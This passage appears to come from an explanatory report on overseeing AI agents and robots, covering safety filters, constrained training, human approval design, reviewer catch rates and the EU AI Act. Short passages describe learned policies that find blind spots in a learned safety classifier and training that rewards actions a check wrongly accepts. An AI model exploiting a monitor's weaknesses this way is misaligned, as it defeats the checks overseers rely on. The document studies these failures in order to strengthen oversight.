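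The game is best read as explaining why a system might cooperate with oversight, since it doesn't give developers a mechanism they could rely on. The shop's refund gate has to work even when the agent is confident and wrong.

### Learning under a perfect filter

Letting the learner count interventions is much less dangerous if a filter checks every command and the policy can't get around it. The remaining worry is that the filter will prevent the policy from learning to do its job well. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) proves that this need not happen.

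Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Training with such a filter has three properties:

- The machine never leaves the safe set, however bad the policy is at first.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy that comes within some margin of the best possible reward with the filter is, when it runs through the same filter, within the same margin of the best policy that never fails.

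The third property holds because a perfect filter lets every safe action through unchanged. The learner can therefore still use any policy that always acts safely, and the filter makes every other policy act safely. So the best result with the filter must be the same as the best result from a safe policy.

The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It also assumes a perfect filter, which is the hardest condition to meet because a filter that is too strict may forbid the best safe behaviour and one that is too loose permits accidents. The theorem describes the eventual result of learning, not how long it takes, so it is consistent with Krasowski and colleagues' finding that some filters and records work better than others in a limited amount of training.

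Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. A predictive filter, which checked whether the car could still come to a safe stop, allowed no violations in either task over five training runs. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of the safe set. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. One method ended a run after any violation, and the other limited the average cost.

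Both filtered policies finished with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the policy with the predictive filter learned faster and earned significantly more reward, probably because it spent less time driving into walls. That filter needs an accurate simulation of the car, which is easier to provide in a benchmark than in a warehouse.

A policy trained this way may still propose driving into a wall, because the filter always turns the proposal into something safe. Oh and colleagues therefore deploy the policy and the filter as a pair. Removing the filter later to save computing time could leave a dangerous policy, even if the pair has a perfect safety record.

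### Writing the constraint into the objective

The usual way to train for a limit on average cost is the *Lagrangian method*. Let R(θ) be the average reward of a policy with parameters θ, C(θ) its average cost, and B the budget. Training then looks for

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −R(θ) + λ(C(θ) − B)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of the constrained quantity, such as a collision. Training raises λ when the policy exceeds its budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the policy is under budget. Suppose the budget is 2 collisions a run, the arm averages 5, and λ starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each collision over budget. The new λ is 1.3, so a shortcut that earns 1.2 more reward but causes one more collision is no longer worth taking, as it was when λ was 1.

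Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated household robot. They trained it in scenes that included tight corners, fragile objects, things balanced on edges and dangerous equipment, and counted a cost of 1 for each violation. The budget was 20% of the cost that the same model incurred when it trained for reward alone. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the average cost of a run:

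| Task | Reward only | Cost subtracted from reward | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.4 | 75.0%; 4.8 | 86.5%; 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.1 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 92.8%; 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%; 43.4 | 45.0%; 18.2 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than with training for reward alone, and the average success rate was 81% rather than 78%. No fixed penalty that met the same cost limit achieved as high a success rate as the adjustable penalty.

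This is a large improvement, but a robot that commits eight violations every time it fetches something is not ready for a home. A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters, as in the £15,000 refund example.

More recent work tries to reduce the remaining violations by using some of a safety filter's logic in training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns an estimate of the safe set from camera images. It trains the policy to pursue the task inside that set and to recover near its edge, rather than trading task performance against safety everywhere. Across five benchmarks, the method cut safety costs by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The learned safety behavior is still stored in the policy's parameters, and nothing separate checks what the robot does.

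### The case for each side

The main argument for learned safety is that it can extend to situations nobody wrote a rule for. A policy that has learned to avoid breaking things might carry a full mug carefully past a laptop, while a collision filter has no rule about spills. Learned safety also adds no computation at run time, and it can affect the whole course of a task. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that methods which intervene only at deployment don't train the policy to avoid unsafe outcomes many steps ahead. For example, a trained policy can choose a path that stays away from a glass, where a filter might only stop the arm once it reaches the glass.

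SafeVLA provides some evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues gave the robot unfamiliar goals and instructions that it almost never carried out. In these runs, the model trained with constraints averaged a cost of 2.2, and the one trained for reward alone averaged 71.7. The constrained model usually stopped after a limited search, while the other kept bumping into things. When the colours, lighting and materials of the scenes changed, the constrained model's average cost when finding an object rose only from 1.9 to 2.9.

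These tests changed the scenes and instructions but didn't introduce a new kind of harm. The training scenes also seem to matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the planned hazards, the safety cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Learned safety may therefore extend beyond the listed hazards, but somebody still has to include varied hazards in training. The evidence from real robots is even thinner, because the paper reports a successful pick-up task on a physical robot but no failure rate.

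People who favour external constraints emphasise that others can inspect and change them. A manager can lower the shop's refund limit without having to retrain the agent and test whether it learned the new limit. The limit also stays in place when the shop replaces its language model. Oh and colleagues similarly point out that one filter can serve any number of policies as long as the machine and the forbidden states stay the same. Hu and colleagues criticise SafeVLA in particular for relying on soft objectives, because nothing enforces a boundary while its robot is working.

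Which side is right depends largely on whether people can specify the harm and measure it in time. When they can, as with refund totals or the force of a gripper, training is unlikely to do better than an external limit, because it could at best make violations rare. For hazards that depend on context, such as a spill or a misleading reply, an external check needs its own learned judge and loses much of its advantage. A separate judge is still useful, because it may not make the same mistakes as the policy.

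### Evidence for using both

The two approaches can be combined, and the best direct evidence for doing so is the penalty result of Krasowski and colleagues. The filter prevented every violation, while the penalty taught the policy to propose fewer actions that needed correcting. Fewer corrections also make the policy less likely to be pushed into unfamiliar states. But the evidence comes from a pendulum and a simulated drone. The SafeVLA experiments include no external filter, so they don't show how much one would add to a model trained with constraints.

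Combining them is riskier if the check is itself a learned model, because training then rewards actions that the check wrongly accepts. Langlois and Everitt cite a case that Saunders and colleagues reported in 2018, in which a policy learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. A drop in blocked actions could therefore mean that the policy has become safer or that it has become better at getting past the filter.

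The number of actions a check blocks is more informative if developers keep a second check out of training and use it only to test the finished policy. If the first check blocks fewer actions but the second finds as much harm as before, the policy has probably learned the first check's weaknesses. Training against an exact rule, such as a cap on the payment account, is safer because the rule has fewer errors to exploit.

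## Choosing where people decide

Rules, filters and training leave some decisions to people, such as whether an unfamiliar object belongs in the carton. The designer has to choose what those people see, when, and how often.

### What each form of involvement allows

| Form | What the person sees | What the person can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | The kinds of action, but no particular case | Every later case | A manager caps refunds at £50 a month |
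| Approving a plan | The intended steps | The approach, before any step runs | An operator approves a packing job |
| Approving one action | The exact action and the facts so far | That action | A supervisor approves an £80 refund |
| Answering when the system asks | A question and some options | The choice between them | An operator tells the arm which mug to pack |
| Watching and taking over | The run as it happens | Everything from then on | An operator stops the arm |
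| Reviewing afterwards | The outcome | Reversible effects, and the limits for next time | A manager reads last month's refunds |

Setting limits takes the least human time per case, because a manager can spend a week on the refund cap and it then applies to thousands of refunds. But the manager can't know in advance about individual cases like Ana's broken mug.

Answering a system's requests for help takes little of a person's time, but it catches mistakes only when the system is uncertain enough to send a request. Someone who watches the whole run can also notice mistakes the system makes with high confidence, but has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens and then understand the situation within seconds.

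Products often combine several forms of oversight. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a browsing agent that asked for confirmation before consequential actions, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some tasks. The mix also changes as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often.

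Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards can't undo it, but it can reveal what the other checks miss. In the earlier example, the shop's gate let through 936 refunds in a month, 5 of them harmful. A manager who reads a random 50 of the 936 has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the 5. If the manager does this every month for a year, and the numbers stay the same, the chance of catching at least one harmful refund rises to about 96%, assuming the manager recognises one on sight.

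None of these forms gives the customer a say when the shop refuses a refund. Zhu and Cai point out that an action may affect people who neither delegated it nor operate the system, and that these people need their own way to object and get a remedy.

### When a review is worth its cost

Approving single actions is the most expensive form for a busy system, so it needs a rule for where to use it. If the action would otherwise go ahead, a review pays when

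p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer notices and stops a harmful action, and L is the loss a harmful action would cause. On the other side, c is the loss from the review itself, f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmless action, and B is the loss from that refusal.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and each review takes one minute and costs about $0.33, at a wage of $20 an hour. If we ignore the cost of false blocks, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is worth paying for when each harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $2,450. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the loss has to exceed about $6,700. Such low rates are plausible, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands than its classifier did.

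False blocks raise both thresholds. If the reviewer refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $5, the thresholds rise to about $3,200 and $8,700.

For a reversible action, L includes only the repair and any damage done before it. That is why deleting an account may deserve a review when locking one doesn't.

A cheap automatic check can make reviews more worthwhile by raising p. The shop's gate flags 64 of 1,000 refunds, and 15 of the 64 are harmful. Suppose the gate sends flagged refunds to a supervisor, who catches half of the harmful ones at $0.33 a review. If we again ignore false blocks, reviewing a flagged refund is worthwhile when a harmful one would lose the shop more than about $3. Only 5 of the other 936 refunds are harmful, so the loss would have to be more than about $125 to justify reviewing them. A refund for a mug is worth reviewing only if the gate has flagged it.

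The estimate of p is often the least reliable part of this calculation, especially for harms that have never happened. If plausible values of p give different answers and the loss is irreversible, it makes sense to use the higher end of the range.

### How extra reviews can catch less

The formula treats d as fixed, but d depends on how many other reviews the same person has to do. Suppose a supervisor has an hour a day to review 60 risky requests, 3 of which are harmful. With a minute for each, the supervisor catches half of the harmful ones, or 1.5 a day.

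The shop then adds 180 routine requests a day, of which an average of 0.18 are harmful. Each request now gets 15 seconds, and d falls to 0.2. The supervisor catches 0.2 × 3.18, or about 0.64 harmful requests a day. The shop does four times as many reviews but stops less than half as much harm. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any shared queue. Adding a review reduces harm only if it stops more harm than is missed because the other reviews get less attention.

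The supervisor comes under pressure to hurry before running out of time. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average one minute, the average wait in a standard queueing model is about 4 minutes at 48 requests an hour and 19 minutes at 57.

Habit lowers d even without time pressure. People who confirm harmless actions all day start to confirm without reading. Anthropic and Perplexity both named this approval fatigue as a weakness in their responses to a US government consultation on agent security.

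A second reviewer can have the same effect. Two people who each independently catch half of the harmful actions will together catch 75%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 25%, together they catch about 44%, less than the 50% that one careful reviewer would catch alone.

### Letting the system ask

A system can save its reviewers' attention by asking only when it is unsure. Language models often sound sure when they are wrong, so their stated confidence isn't reliable by itself. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

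In their system, KnowNo, a language model lists four possible next steps for a robot. The software adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and records the probability that the model gives to each. The method then works like this:

1. Collect N scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option.
2. Score each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q. Here ε is the failure rate the user will accept.
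4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose there are nine scenarios and the user accepts a 20% failure rate. The model gave the correct options these probabilities:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.15

The scores therefore run from 0.05 to 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35.

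Someone now tells the arm to pack "the mug". If the model gives 0.48 to the blue mug and 0.40 to the white one, both stay in the set and the arm asks which one to pack. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.18, only the blue mug stays and the arm packs it. With a 10% failure rate, q would be 0.85 and the cut-off 0.15, so the arm would ask in both cases.

The method works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of scoring no higher than q, in which case the correct option is in the set. This holds no matter how inaccurate the model's confidence estimates are.

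The 80% is an average over calibration sets, and nine scenarios are far too few to rely on. About 1 in 100 sets of that size would give a cut-off that keeps the correct option less than 46% of the time. With 400 scenarios, that 46% rises to about 75%. Ren and colleagues use 400 and tighten the cut-off so that a given calibration set meets the target with 99% probability. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

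In a multi-step task, each action affects later steps, so the steps aren't independent. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole runs and scores each run by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step.

On a real arm that sorted toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo chose correctly throughout in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%. Without help, the arm completed the task in 38% of trials. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, which is a lot for sorting three items. A robot with a weaker language model has to ask more often to reach the same target. In a kitchen task, the robot asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. Both models are old, so a robot using a current one might need less help.

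The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that new scenarios resemble the calibration set. If the shop starts packing glassware, someone has to calibrate again. ConformalDAgger, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, relaxes the assumption that new scenarios resemble the calibration set. It uses intermittent feedback to adjust the robot's uncertainty estimates during operation, and the robot asks for help more often when the expert's behaviour changes.

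KnowNo also counts all failures equally. One of its test instructions is to put a bowl in the microwave when one bowl is plastic and the other is metal. A robot could meet an 85% success target even if every failure involved microwaving the metal bowl. Asking when unsure is a good way to resolve ambiguity, but an action with a very large L needs review even when the system is confident.

### Sharing control on a budget

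Handing over control of a moving robot takes more of a person's time than answering a question. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) measures the burden roughly as

number of handovers × (delay per handover + length of the intervention)

Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to switch to the robot and back, and 5 seconds to correct it. Six handovers then take 90 seconds. Shortening every correction by one second saves 6 seconds, while avoiding one handover saves 15. The method therefore keeps the number of handovers within a limit that the user sets, and reserves them for situations that are unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. Fleet-DAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to a few supervisors who share many robots.

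The choice can also come before the task starts. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), the system decides for each attempt whether to request a human demonstration or let an automatic controller try, taking into account the human time each would take. If a demonstration takes one minute and rescuing a failed robot takes three, the robot should ask when its chance of failure is above one third. Early in training, it should ask at a lower chance of failure, because each demonstration also improves the policy.

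Often nobody knows in advance whether the person or the machine will do better in a given situation. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns this by trying both. The paper proves that the algorithm's total shortfall against the best switching rule grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. This approach suits tasks with small, repeated losses, but not account deletion, where a single wrong assignment during learning could do permanent harm.

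### Blocking catastrophes during training

A person can also supervise a policy closely for a while and then pass the job to software. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the software keeps a list of the actions that the person blocks, so the person can stop watching once the list is complete. This works only if there are few enough dangerous actions to list.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used a classifier instead of the list. A person watched an agent learn a slowed-down Atari game for about four hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person had to recognise danger but didn't need to be good at the game.

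In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the classifier had failed badly because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the level, and after 16 million frames it found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

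The classifier also had to stay in place after training. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 games, because continued learning made it forget the earlier penalties.

The larger obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took a little over four hours of watching (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). The agent was new and tried the move often. If it had already learned to avoid the move and tried it only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days of watching without a break. Waiting for harms to occur therefore takes longest when they are rare. Saunders and colleagues suggest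 deliberately seeking out catastrophes, and calling the person back only when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations.

Claude Code's auto mode avoids most of this labour, because its classifier follows written instructions instead of learning from thousands of human decisions.

### AI supervisors at irreversible steps

If language models can judge individual actions, they might also take over some of the supervisor's work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated retailer's back office, where small language models handled late deliveries, product recalls and damage reports. A supervising model saw the run so far and the pending action before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or final "task complete". It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

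The simulation can return to any earlier state, so the researchers could measure the effect of an intervention. They restored the moment before the agent's original action, then let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from the original. The supervisor's score is the difference in success rate, minus 5 percentage points for interrupting. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure.

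| Supervisor | Average net score | Gain in failing runs | Interventions in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 |

The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. They also wrote the most reasoning at each step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so a shop might be able to afford a supervisor that checks every irreversible action.

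How well a model explained failures did not reliably predict how well it prevented them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a complete failed run and knew that it had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised the same runs live, it raised the rate by 30.6 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that Canale and Soulis tested in both roles showed no clear gap, so the difference may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

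The supervisors' results look better than they should because such a high share of the runs, 71%, were failing. DeepSeek's model intervened in all 62 failing runs and 3 of the 25 good ones. If those rates held and only 1% of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, it would intervene in about 129 runs, 119 of which would have succeeded anyway. If it had no effect on good runs, the 5-point charge would cancel its benefit once fewer than about 1.5% of runs were failing. Unnecessary interventions did almost no damage in this simulation because the agent usually still finished the task, but they might do more in a live shop.

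The study also had no human supervisors for comparison, and the agents made honest mistakes in a single simulated business. It supports trying an AI supervisor as a first reviewer that passes doubtful cases to a person, but not removing the person from decisions that could cause a very large loss.

### Designing the request

When a case does reach a person, the request itself affects d. A message that reads "The agent wants to help Ana with her order. Approve?" gives the supervisor nothing to check. A useful request for an £80 refund might contain:

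| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Refund £80 on order 5140 to the card that paid for it |
| Reason for asking | The refund is above the £50 monthly limit |
| Known facts | Ana paid £80 (database) and proved her identity at 10:14 (gate's log) |
| Missing facts | No photograph of the damage |
| Effect of refusing | The order stays as it is, and a member of staff contacts Ana |
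| Expiry | 17:00 today |

The gate should build this from the tool call it is holding, not from the agent's description, which might leave out the amount or repeat a false claim from a customer's message. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes approval gates as part of the harness, the software around the model.

The supervisor's approval, like a customer's confirmation in LeanGuard, should cover only the exact call that the gate is holding. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit a call. An edited call is a new action, so the gate has to check it again.

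An approval should expire because the facts behind it can change. If a supervisor approves Ana's refund at 10:30, a colleague might refund her by phone at 11:00, and acting on the approval after that would pay her twice. The gate should check the rule again immediately before it pays. If nobody answers the approval request in time, the case can go to another supervisor. The refund shouldn't go ahead by default, because refunds would then go through unreviewed whenever supervisors were busy.

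Waiting for a person's decision is less disruptive if the gate holds only the work that depends on it. While Ana's refund waits, the agent can still report the damage to the warehouse and answer her question about another parcel, but it can't tell her that the refund is on its way. The arm can leave an unfamiliar object in the tray and pack the mugs around it if it can reach them without touching the object.

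### What the law and the Singapore Consensus ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these design choices into legal duties. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring and credit. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people who oversee it must be able to:

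- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

The Article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum detection rate. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, it generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because two reviewers may otherwise rely on each other.

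The shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) places customer-service agents that issue refunds under Article 50, which requires the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. The same agent could become high-risk if it took part in credit or insurance decisions, and an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk from the start. Because the duties depend on what the agent does, the paper tells providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems and data it uses, and the people it affects.

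The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so a developer who starts now has to work from the text of the Article.

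The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers agents in more detail but has no legal force. More than 100 people and organizations from 13 countries contributed, including AI companies and government safety institutes. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, two of which directly concern where people decide. *Human oversight* calls for people to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Interruptibility* means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls that the agent can't tamper with.

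The companion report also recommends relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible in principle, but the evidence of reliability depends on how many harmful actions the reviewers catch. If 1,000 reviews find no harmful action and the reviewers miss nothing, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If they catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, the same clean record is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.2%, or 22 harmful actions in the 1,000. A shop could reasonably relax its reviews of small refunds on that evidence, but not of account deletions.

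## Testing whether people can do the job they are given

Every calculation about human review depends on the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Designers often guess this share, but they can measure it fairly simply by mixing known harmful actions with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones the reviewer refuses.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

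The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so placing them behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

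Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command. Some of the decline may therefore come from a different mix of testers late in the session rather than from fatigue.

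Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify changing its default, which is a reason for caution. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database to protect, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Chance is a much smaller concern, because with a sample this large the true rate for such testers is very likely between 12% and 16%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which makes the catch rate hard to interpret.

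Planting only one command per person also cannot show how the skill is distributed. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might catch nearly all of them while the others catch none. An employer would change the job in the first case and choose different reviewers in the second. Planting several commands for each person would distinguish the two.

### What users do with their own agents

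Anthropic's records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting, but nobody knows which of the recorded actions were dangerous. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which could be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, so we can't compare the two rates to learn how well users detect danger. The difference does suggest that people will read and dispute proposals when they care about the subject and aren't asked too often.

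Many users also get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company should check its employees' settings before relying on these prompts as a safeguard.

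Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The share of the agent's turns that users interrupted also rose over that range, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

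This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the experienced users prevent harm. Users as a whole interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons The Decoder lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, and interruption rates don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. Oversight was also less common on complex tasks. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% had some form of human oversight on simple tasks such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on complex ones such as searching for unknown security flaws.

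### Attention, skill and the Tempe crash

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what is going on. Yet the operator has to take over in exactly the cases the machine can't handle.

Two tendencies make this worse. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation complacency* is watching a machine less carefully because it usually works. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. After a fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research on complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which cites evidence from air traffic control, simulated industrial monitoring,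 aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Improving a policy can therefore make its supervisor less useful. Suppose an update cuts harmful actions from 10 in 1,000 to 2, and the supervisor's catch rate falls from 50% to 20% as a result. The number of harmful actions that get through falls from 5 per 1,000 to 1.6, so the update is still worth having. But the supervisor now stops 0.4 per 1,000 instead of 5, for the same wages.

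People also need time to take over. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when prompted in non-urgent conditions. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 350 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and less consistent than those who had been monitoring the car.

The NTSB investigated a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car driven by Uber's software at about 72 km/h hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed braking for a second, partly to give the human operator time to take control.

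The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. This operator looked up about 1 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The operator had completed three weeks of training, driven the same route 73 times with the software in control, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but none of this measured whether she watched the road. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors.

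One crash can't show how often operators stop watching, and streaming a show at work is an extreme case. But this crash does allow a comparison with an automatic safeguard. Uber's setup switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. With so little time to react, a second automatic brake was a better safeguard than a person who had to stay alert for hours.

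### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and the person who approves them is usually trying to get other work done, so approving becomes a habit. People who stop doing the task themselves gradually lose the skill to judge whether it is done well, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

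They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains on them, the agent learns to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence comes from people who wrote essays with a language model, and some from developers' accounts of their own boredom. This evidence supports the idea that people think less hard when a machine does the work, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions a supervisor catches after a year in the job. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% doesn't measure that either, because a single session is too short for anybody to lose a skill.

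One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent needs authorisation for actions that are part of a longer plan. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but doesn't show that people will fail. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor reviewers before they have formed their own opinion.

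The remedies they collect treat different causes, so it helps to know which cause is at work:

| Problem | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Compulsory breaks, shorter shifts, rotation between tasks |
| Lost skill | Regular practice at the task without the agent |
| Accepting the agent's view | Reviewers record their own decision first, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
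| Too many small approvals | Automatic checks for routine properties, and related changes grouped into one review |
| Pressure to approve | No output targets, and no reviewers who gain from approval |
| Decline that nobody notices | Planted errors, and alerts when review times fall but approval rates don't |

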